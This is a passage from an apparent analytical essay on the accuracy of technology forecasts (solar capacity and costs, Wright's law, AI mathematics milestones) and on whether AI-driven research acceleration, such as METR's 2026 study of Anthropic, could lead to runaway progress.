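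Good recent data did not prevent another miss. Waymo said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but with weeks to go its official figure was about half that. Ford's forecast was wrong for Ford, which closed its project in 2022, even though another company succeeded in 2026. Investors and city planners need the date to be roughly right, and a forecast without a date can always be defended as early.

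### Solar power

Official forecasts of solar power, by contrast, were too low. Governments use the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* for planning. Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026) compares the main scenario from the 2010 edition with what countries installed.

| End of year | Capacity in the 2010 scenario | Actual capacity | Ratio |
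| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 57 gigawatts | 222 gigawatts | 3.9 |
| 2020 | 110 gigawatts | 710 gigawatts | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 197 gigawatts | 2,383 gigawatts | 12.1 |

The scenario projected that capacity would grow 13% a year between 2015 and 2025. Capacity actually grew 27% a year, and in 2017 it passed the level projected for 2030.

The agency repeated this mistake for years. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes a well-known chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, in which each new outlook starts from the latest, higher installations and then projects about the same additions every year. In its 2010 outlook, the agency expected annual additions of less than 10 gigawatts, according to DW, but the world added almost 99 gigawatts in 2017. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* reports that even the most optimistic scenarios, which the environmental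 group Greenpeace published between 2007 and 2010, were too low.

The International Energy Agency's outlooks are usually defended as scenarios, which show what would follow from certain policies, rather than forecasts. A critic quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) objects that this excuses any error. The defence describes the method correctly, but errors that always go in one direction still suggest a fault in the assumptions. The same outlooks were largely accurate about total energy demand, according to a review of those from 1993 to 2022 that pv magazine describes. Total demand grows slowly, so assuming little change works well for it, but that assumption works badly for something that doubles every three years.

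Forecasters also underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in solar costs from 2010 to 2020. The average projection was 2.6% and none reached 6%, but costs fell 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual fall leaves 77% of the original cost and a 15% fall leaves 20%.

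Extending an exponential trend can go wrong too. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) noted that solar energy had grown 42.5% a year for three decades. As an illustration rather than a prediction, it calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that rate continued. In 2025 solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Its share of all energy was smaller, because most energy use isn't electric. The best forecast would have been between the agency's flat line and the old trend.

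### Wright's law

Some forecasters did much better on solar costs by using a rule from 1936. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. If C₀ is the cost when cumulative production is x₀, *Wright's law* gives the cost at a later total x as

C = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that b is 0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling cuts their cost by 23%.

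World solar capacity grew from 222 to 2,383 gigawatts between 2015 and 2025, or 10.7-fold. If capacity stands in for cumulative production, the law predicts that a panel costing $100 in 2015 would cost

$100 × 10.7^(−0.38) ≈ $41

ten years later. Someone who used the same law with the 2010 scenario's capacity figures would have predicted $62. The formula needs a forecast of production, and a bad one spoils the result.

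The table gives the rates for five products, calculated from the parameters that Lafond and colleagues published. The data end before 2017, and the wind series covers only 19 years.

| Product | Fall in cost per doubling | Time for cumulative production to double | Fall in cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 44% | 1.2 years | 39% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 38% | 1.1 years | 36% |
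| Solar panels | 23% | 2.2 years | 11% |
| Beer | 15% | 4.7 years | 4% |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 1.9 years | 4% |

#### How well it predicts

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's law and several other forecasting rules on 62 technologies. They made forecasts using only the data available at a past date, then compared them with later costs. Wright's law was the most accurate. A simpler rule, that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, performed nearly as well because production usually grows at a fairly steady rate, and when it does, the two rules give almost the same forecasts.

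Nagy and colleagues also forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. Electricity from large solar plants typically costs about two thirds as much, which implies a forecast of 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8. The International Renewable Energy Agency later put the 2020 average for new large plants at 5.7 cents. The forecast was slightly optimistic, but the actual cost was well within the range.

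A good forecasting method should also accurately estimate how large its errors will be. Way and colleagues report that, in roughly 6,000 test forecasts for 50 technologies, errors up to 20 years ahead were about as large as the method predicted. Those tests used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. A newer model of the same general kind, in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), still overestimated solar costs in every country shown.

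The more serious limitation is that most technologies don't get steadily cheaper. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of the vast majority has stayed roughly constant, and that nuclear power has become more expensive. Lafond and colleagues took their data from published studies of learning curves and acknowledge that these technologies are not a representative sample. Wright's law is therefore good for forecasting the cost of a technology that is already getting cheaper, but much worse for predicting which new technologies will do so.

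A product's design gives some indication of how quickly its cost will fall. Factories make millions of identical solar panels, whereas builders assemble each nuclear reactor on site and often change the design. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each unit has to be adapted to its site. In tests on past data for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the method's cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs.

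#### Which AI costs behave this way

Processors and memory chips are the clearest candidates, since factories make them in huge numbers to a standard design. The price of a fixed level of AI capability may be another. It fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions that Gundlach and colleagues studied, while Google's token use recently grew about sevenfold in a year, or 2.8 doublings. Together, these figures imply that the price falls about 45% each time use doubles, close to the rate for transistors.

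That comparison is only suggestive, because it combines one company's use with market prices from a different period. Lower prices also lead people to use more tokens, so use and price affect each other. It also isn't clear whose production should count towards learning. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that the same learning rate can produce very different forecasts, depending on how far experience spreads between regions and types of machine. If AI companies learn only from their own customers, each one learns more slowly than the industry total suggests.

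Other AI costs are less likely to follow Wright's law. A grid connection or a hospital's software installation is a one-off project, more like building a reactor than manufacturing solar panels. Checking an agent's work takes a person's time, and wages don't fall as more people do it. The law doesn't apply to the price of frontier models, because the product keeps changing.

### AI in mathematics

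Forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI's mathematical ability, even when they were experts or had good records in other fields.

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2016: a system matches the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university competition | About 2050 | December 2025: Axiom Math's system solved all 12 of that year's problems, some after the time limit |
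| Professional forecasters, 2021: score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 13% in mid-2022 and 52% in mid-2025 | 50% in June 2022 |
| Tournament, 2022: gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 (AI experts) or 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |

The 2016 forecast comes from a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, and the 2021 forecast from a project by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt's forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 7% to 13% in a year. It rose to 50%, nearly the score they had expected three years after that. In the 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have an excellent record on political and economic questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025. The AI experts gave it 8.6%.

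Plans for formal proofs became outdated just as quickly. In October 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year project on Fermat's Last Theorem. Its first goal was to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. Anthropic's agents completed the entire formal proof less than two years later.

Forecasters who expected the slow progress of the years before 2021 to continue underestimated how much it would help to have answers that are easy to check once developers applied large language models and far more computing power. They underestimated capability, but that doesn't show that forecasts of cost or adoption are also too cautious. Hinton's forecast about radiologists, for instance, overestimated adoption.

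In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, without human help, but not until 1996. Someone who remembered the failed prediction might have felt justified in doubting AI's prospects in mathematics in 2021, just before progress became very fast.

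### Studies of forecast accuracy

In the largest early study of AI predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) collected 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI going back to 1950. Over a third of the forecasts put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Current forecasts looked much like those that had already failed. Experts' forecasts were also similar to those of non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to give little advantage in predicting the date.

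The comparison with failed forecasts is limited because the failed group was bound to consist of short forecasts. A forecast from 1992, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date within 20 years. Longer forecasts were still open. The study is good evidence that forecasters disagreed and that many were too optimistic, but it can't show that the forecasts still open in 2012 would fail.

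Experts in other fields have similar problems. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that many expert forecasts of cost and performance are inaccurate and seriously overconfident, and that results fall outside the stated range too often. Simple models based on past data have forecast energy costs better than experts asked directly. Experts seem to be more useful for judging a technology's features, such as its complexity, than for predicting its price.

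#### The objection that famous failures are a biased sample

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often forecasts fail. People still repeat the prediction that electricity would be "too cheap to meter" because it was so wrong, and they rarely quote forecasts that came true on time. Suppose that out of 1,000 forecasts, 500 are about right, 250 are too optimistic and 250 are too cautious. If writers remember 20% of the overly optimistic forecasts and 2% of the rest, they will remember 50 that were too optimistic and 15 others. More than three quarters of the forecasts they remember will be too optimistic, compared with a quarter of all the forecasts made.

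People remember surprises, so the cases of nuclear power, Concorde, driverless cars, solar power and mathematics are a biased sample. They can show how forecasts fail, but not how often.

Checking a list of forecasts written before the outcomes were known avoids much of the bias of picking examples in hindsight. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. A panel assembled by Richard Albright in 2002 judged that fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. This is only one list, and a panel can be generous to vague predictions, but the result suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the field.

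#### What a fair comparison class would need

To estimate how far to trust a new AI forecast, a researcher would need a set of past forecasts with these features:

- Someone chose them by a fixed rule, such as every entry in a survey, without looking at the results.
- Each names a date and a result precise enough to mark as right or wrong.
- Forecasts of capability, cost and adoption are in separate groups.
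- The technologies were at a similar stage when the forecasters wrote. A product already on sale is a poor comparison for an idea in a laboratory.
- The set covers many technologies, and each counts about equally.

The 2,905 solar cost projections came from only nine teams and concern one technology over one decade. They are overwhelming evidence that those teams' models were too pessimistic about solar, but they count as little more than one case when estimating how often forecasters underestimate a new technology.

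No existing set meets all these requirements for AI, so for now a forecaster has to use a different comparison for each part of a claim. Chips and solar panels are reasonable guides to the price of a standard AI service, while large software projects are better guides to how long a hospital will take to install it. The dated forecasts in mathematics are probably the closest match for new capabilities, but only where answers are as easy to check as they are in mathematics.

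## What the criteria imply for forecasts of runaway progress

High costs, unreliable agents and slow adoption are good reasons to expect AI to change most industries gradually. They may matter much less inside an AI company, where AI can help build better AI. Some forecasters think this will make each improvement arrive sooner than the last, until a few months bring as much progress as several years do now.

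### The argument and its premises

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for such a change and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

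The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar date from trends in hardware. As Erdil (2025) recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second. He combined this estimate with Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of chips, and predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2029.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, put dates on Good's argument. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research later that year and is far better than people at almost everything by December. At the end of 2025, the project's new model put the full automation of coding about three years or more later than the old one had, partly because the project assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In April 2026, the forecasters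 moved their dates earlier, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of coding at mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's at mid-2030.

Good wrote only about ability. A forecast with dates needs five premises:

- AI can do the work of AI research, or enough of it to matter.
- It can do so at a cost that a laboratory can afford.
- The laboratory has enough computing power to test the ideas.
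- The gains don't run out.
- Each round of improvement finishes soon enough to speed up the next.

People often call this process *recursive self-improvement*, but they mean different things by it. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some writers use the term for any feedback from better models to model development, while others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating or needs no people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper with seven other economists, they ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". AI can speed up research a good deal without reaching that point, for example if progress doubles in speed and then stays at the new speed.

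### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

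METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

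That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. The gap may exist because Anthropic's early scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper. The index also covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it can't show whether progress on open-ended work has doubled too.

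Measured acceleration also depends on which models are counted. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it added models Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who track only public models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

#### How much of it is due to AI

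METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the models would still have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is a large effect but less than a doubling.

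METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes the result more striking, because computing power has driven much of AI's progress. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs and half from research, and the first half continued at its old pace. For the total to reach 1.9, research must have gone 2.8 times as fast:

0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9

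The even split is only an illustration. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, Anthropic removed the actual breakdown between computing power, data and algorithms from the report.

Part of the faster research could be due to rising inputs, as Anthropic may have put more people, experiments and data into it. Its accounts are consistent with this. Its computing and infrastructure costs, excluding the cost of serving customers, rose fivefold from $1.31 billion in the first half of 2025 to $6.57 billion in the first half of 2026. Fast growth in inputs explains fast progress, but it explains an acceleration only if the inputs grew faster than before, and two half-years of figures are too few to tell whether they did. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

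If better AI caused the speed-up, still better AI may increase it, but if money caused it, the speed-up will last only while spending keeps growing unusually fast. The two causes are connected, because better models bring in the revenue that pays for research. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

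#### What Anthropic removed

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed data came in. Outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of several bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

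Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

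The redactions make the bottleneck finding much weaker public evidence than the benchmark trend, because readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR's own staff disagreed about how to interpret the data. It counts in METR's favour that its team did not expect the result. Mowshowitz notes that they had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

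METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the company's public report from August. It agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

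METR's result supports the view that AI will speed up research well before it can do the whole job. Mowshowitz estimates that it puts Anthropic several months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. The result doesn't show that AI can run the research, and staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant. However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

### Why twelve times faster can mean twice as fast

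In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate for some of the work, Anthropic could still be improving its models only twice as fast.

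Suppose AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The work as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8. A project that used to take 100 days now takes about 54, and 50 of those are for the half that AI didn't speed up.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 12 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
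| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |

Both sides can use this table. For someone who expects gradual change, the top row shows why large gains on single tasks matter so little overall. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, for example, each new model tries to make training code run faster, a task that takes up a small part of anyone's week. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

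The lower rows show how the overall speed-up could jump. If AI goes from helping with half of the work to helping with 95%, the overall speed-up rises from 1.8 times to 7.7 times, even if AI works no faster on any task. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence that the speed-up will stay modest. It matters more whether AI is starting to help with the remaining work, such as choosing which experiments to run.

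#### Code, speed and value

Measures of code output have the same problem as the polls. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) uses standard economic models to estimate that the eightfold rise would more than double a researcher's total output if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer or worse.

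Outside estimates from the same year were lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from before the release of Mythos Preview, put OpenAI and Anthropic's speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times soon afterwards.

People also mean different things by a speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for a claimed fourfold speed-up: the company should be equally happy if every technical employee lost AI but could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median reported gain in speed was threefold, well above the reported gain in value. METR's staff estimated the lowest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew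 how badly people had judged their own productivity in METR's earlier trial.

### What a laboratory can afford

A laboratory can pay far more for an agent that improves its models than a company can pay for one that handles invoices, because one improvement applies to everything the laboratory trains afterwards, while the company can't pay more than processing the invoices is worth to it. At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic spends about $13 billion a year on computing beyond the cost of serving customers. A method that makes this computing 1% more efficient is worth about $130 million a year.

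Suppose an agent proposes 100 such methods and five of them work. A full-scale test costs $1 million and a small test costs $1,000. If small tests reliably identify the five, the laboratory spends $100,000 on small tests and $5 million on full-scale ones, or about $1 million per useful method. If only full-scale tests can identify them, it spends $100 million, or $20 million per useful method. The agent pays for itself in both cases, even though 95% of its proposals fail.

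Laboratories appear willing to spend on coding agents. A chart from OpenAI that Willison describes shows the median researcher's daily use rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $2,400 by October. An ordinary firm would have to ask whether hiring a second employee would be a better use of that money, but OpenAI can hire few people who could do the same job.

METR's expenditure horizons suggest that agents working alone soon stop making progress on a hard research problem, however large the budget. But Anthropic's researchers mostly work alongside AI, and a person who supplies the next idea whenever the agent gets stuck can make far better use of a large budget.

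Unreliability is a greater problem when failures go unnoticed. A bad training method that passes its tests could affect every later model, including the ones that do the next round of research. engineering87 (2026) argues in *When AI Builds Itself* that these inherited errors are a more interesting risk than speed. The risk could also slow progress, since a careful laboratory would have to check more as AI did more of the work.

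### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

In the example of the 100 methods, the expensive route was affordable, but it needed 100 full-scale tests. A laboratory might have enough money for those tests but too few processors. This shortage of processors is the most common objection to forecasts of runaway progress. An AI company could soon run the equivalent of a million researchers, but they would all have to share the same computers for their experiments.

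Economists describe the question with an *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L be research labour, from people or AI, and K the computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 today. If the two matter equally at the start, research output is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is below 1, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can contribute, as with eggs and flour in a cake. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(L × K). The table shows how much faster research goes when labour increases but computing power doesn't.

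| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times as much | 1.6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can make research more than twice as fast, while if σ is 2, there is no limit. But the three values of σ give quite similar results for a fourfold increase in labour, so the speed-up at Anthropic so far is nearly useless for telling which value is right. The difference matters most for much larger increases, which have not happened yet.

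Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite results: labour could replace computing power when they counted computing power in the ordinary way, but each limited the other when they allowed for the growing size of frontier models. The results differ because a laboratory whose computing power grows tenfold can still run only as many frontier-sized experiments as before if frontier models also become ten times larger.

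The dispute therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a trick that helps a small model usually helps a large one, a million AI researchers could find many improvements with modest computing power. They could also choose experiments better, stop bad ones early and write faster code. If important effects appear only in large models, most of those researchers would have little to do. Both happen in practice, probably in different proportions for different kinds of research.

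A laboratory could also move processors from serving customers to research, but the gain would be limited. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $6.57 billion on everything else. Moving all of the first amount to research would be a one-time increase of about 36% and would leave the company without revenue.

### Whether the gains run out

Even with enough experiments, improvements may become harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought say that runaway progress requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double the efficiency of AI software. Efficiency here means the amount of useful work the software does on given chips.

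Let S be the total research effort to date and A the efficiency of the software, with

A = S^r

where both start at 1. Each doubling of S then multiplies A by 2^r. Now suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows at a rate proportional to A. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

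2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is greater than 1, this factor is less than one and the doublings come faster and faster. If r is less than 1, they slow down, even though AI does all the work. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 8.5 months | 12 months | 44 months |
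| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 17 months |

Eth and Davidson thought r could well be above 1, but the estimates are very uncertain and range from below 1 to above it. They also come from a period when computing power grew rapidly alongside the number of researchers, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The value of r should also fall at some point, because software on a given chip can't become infinitely efficient.

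A shortage of computing power makes the condition stricter. If σ is 1 and labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed computing power makes research only 1.4 times as fast. S then grows in proportion to the square root of A, so runaway progress requires r to be above 2. An r of 1.2, which would be enough if experiments were unlimited, is far too low. If σ is well below 1, fixed computing power eventually stops the acceleration for any constant r.

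Forecasts that the gains would soon run out have not done well lately. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power and could no longer expand so quickly. In METR's November update, horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump with Mythos Preview might be temporary because the model was unusually large for its time. METR found that training compute did not grow faster than before, which is evidence against model size explaining the whole year's gains, but a single model could still have been above the trend.

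In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list other reasons an acceleration might not last. Data or the computing power to run the AI researchers could run short. AI might also become very good at research, or just at designing algorithms, without improving as much at anything else. They find none of the evidence for these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The least certain part of their model is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The missing parts of METR's report might also have helped outsiders estimate this.

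#### The time each round takes

Progress can compound only as fast as each better model reaches the people and agents who build the next one. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If each model helped build the next, the cycle took a month or two.

Training time sets a minimum length for each round of AI development. Suppose a round consists of four months of research and two months of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the round takes 2.4 months instead of six, so progress is 2.5 times as fast. To go much faster, the laboratory would have to shorten its training runs or find improvements that don't need a new run, such as better scaffolds. Building new data centres takes even longer, so a forecast of runaway progress within a year has to rely mostly on chips that already exist.

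### When practical limits restrain the forecasts

Whether a practical limit restrains runaway progress depends on how AI research turns out to work.

| Practical limit | It restrains the forecast if | It has little effect if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of agents | Agents stop making progress whatever the budget | One success repays many failures |
| Reliability | Mistakes appear late or stay hidden | A cheap test catches them |
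| Experiments | New methods need tests on frontier-sized models | Small tests predict the results of large ones |
| Electricity and chips | Progress needs ever larger training runs | Better software is enough |
| Adoption | The company needs more revenue to continue | It already has the money and the processors |

A forecaster who rejects runaway progress because agents are too expensive for most offices, or because hospitals are slow to adopt them, is applying the wrong test. Adoption still matters over several years, because a company that lost its customers would eventually have to cut its research. Limits on investment and electricity likewise matter more for a forecast about the 2030s than for one about next year.

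Naam's finding that agents succeed reliably only on short real tasks is more relevant, because some of the tasks came from OpenAI's own researchers. It suggests that people still have to divide up the work and check the parts. This is tolerable if researchers can quickly discard bad attempts, but expensive experiments are a more serious obstacle because they limit how many attempts anyone can test.

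### Whether present limits say much about future systems

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil objects more generally to judging the future by what AI can do now. Erdil argues that people who do so tend to imagine today's systems with fewer faults and miss abilities that don't exist yet. In 2013 an influential study of automation assumed that programmers would have to spell out every step for a computer. By the late 2010s, economists described AI as a machine for making predictions. A 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text, which later became AI's best-known abilities.

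Erdil accepts that current trends are often the better guide for tasks AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to start from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds, so their learning took about 10²⁴ operations. The computation used to train frontier models passed that level around 2023. Erdil thinks the missing piece is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

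Erdil then estimates the chance of finding one. The search might take up to 10⁴⁵ operations, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. If developers have already done 10³⁰ and reach 10³³ by the end of the decade, they will cover three of the remaining 15 powers of ten. If the search is equally likely to succeed in any of them, the chance is 20%. He halves this because the model may be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he thinks the true figure is significantly higher.

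A sceptic can accept the history but reject the 20% estimate, which assumes without evidence that every power of ten is equally likely. On the same reasoning, the chance by 2030 is zero if the search needs at least 10³⁵ operations. The brain also shows only that such a system is possible in principle, not when anyone will build one, what it will cost to run or how often it will fail.

Erdil's objection is strong against the view that today's failures are permanent. In the summer of 2026, agents could not turn an open question into an acceptable conference paper, but the forecasts in mathematics show how quickly such a limit can disappear. The objection gives much less support to a particular date, and it doesn't establish that progress will feed on itself, because AI could gain many new abilities at a steady pace.

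In Patel's 2025 interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. Besiroglu compares it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines did become far more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also had to change. On this view, very capable AI researchers would be only one of many things the economy needs in order to grow much faster. Both men still expect explosive economic growth eventually, and their forecasts put the decisive advances in AI after 2045.
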